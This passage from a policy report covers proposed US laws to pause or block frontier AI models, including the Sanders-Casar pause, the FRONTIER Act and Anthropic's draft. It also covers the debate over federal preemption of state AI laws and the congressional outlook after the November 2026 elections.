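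Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed the strictest rule. Their bill would pause the training of any system past 10²⁵ operations until a new department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would also ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. The pause wouldn't depend on detecting dangerous abilities, so developers couldn't avoid it by hiding them, but it would also stop many models that posed no such danger.

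Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would limit officials' power to repeat the June suspension. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the new procedure. They might still be able to use export law if they gave a different reason, such as keeping an advanced technology away from foreign rivals. Anthropic's draft looks broader because it would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

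In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could go to court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September. Their talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

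### Whether federal law should replace state law

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt state law by stopping states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is aimed at.

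The best argument for federal preemption is that the most capable models are national products. A developer can't sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for New York, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everybody. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting rules fall hardest on small companies. That may be true of AI laws in general, but it is a weak objection to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The association also estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes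 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied on the same panel that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would leave cross-border catastrophic risks to the federal government, but objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of removing them.

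For thresholds, the content of a federal law matters more than the principle of overriding state law. A federal rule with a power to stop dangerous models would be a good replacement for three state laws that lack one. But if Congress overrode the states and only required developers to publish and report, no state could later attach a firmer response to a crossed threshold in the areas the federal law covered. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a compromise in which the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive.

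The administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 it ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already displaces some of them. The privacy group EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

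### Congress after the November elections

None of the proposed powers to stop a model had become law by early December. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one, in which Democrats will control both houses after winning them in November. Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

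A law that lets officials stop a model will need Republican votes and probably the president's signature. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Their House majority, at least 259 of 435 seats, is well below the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.
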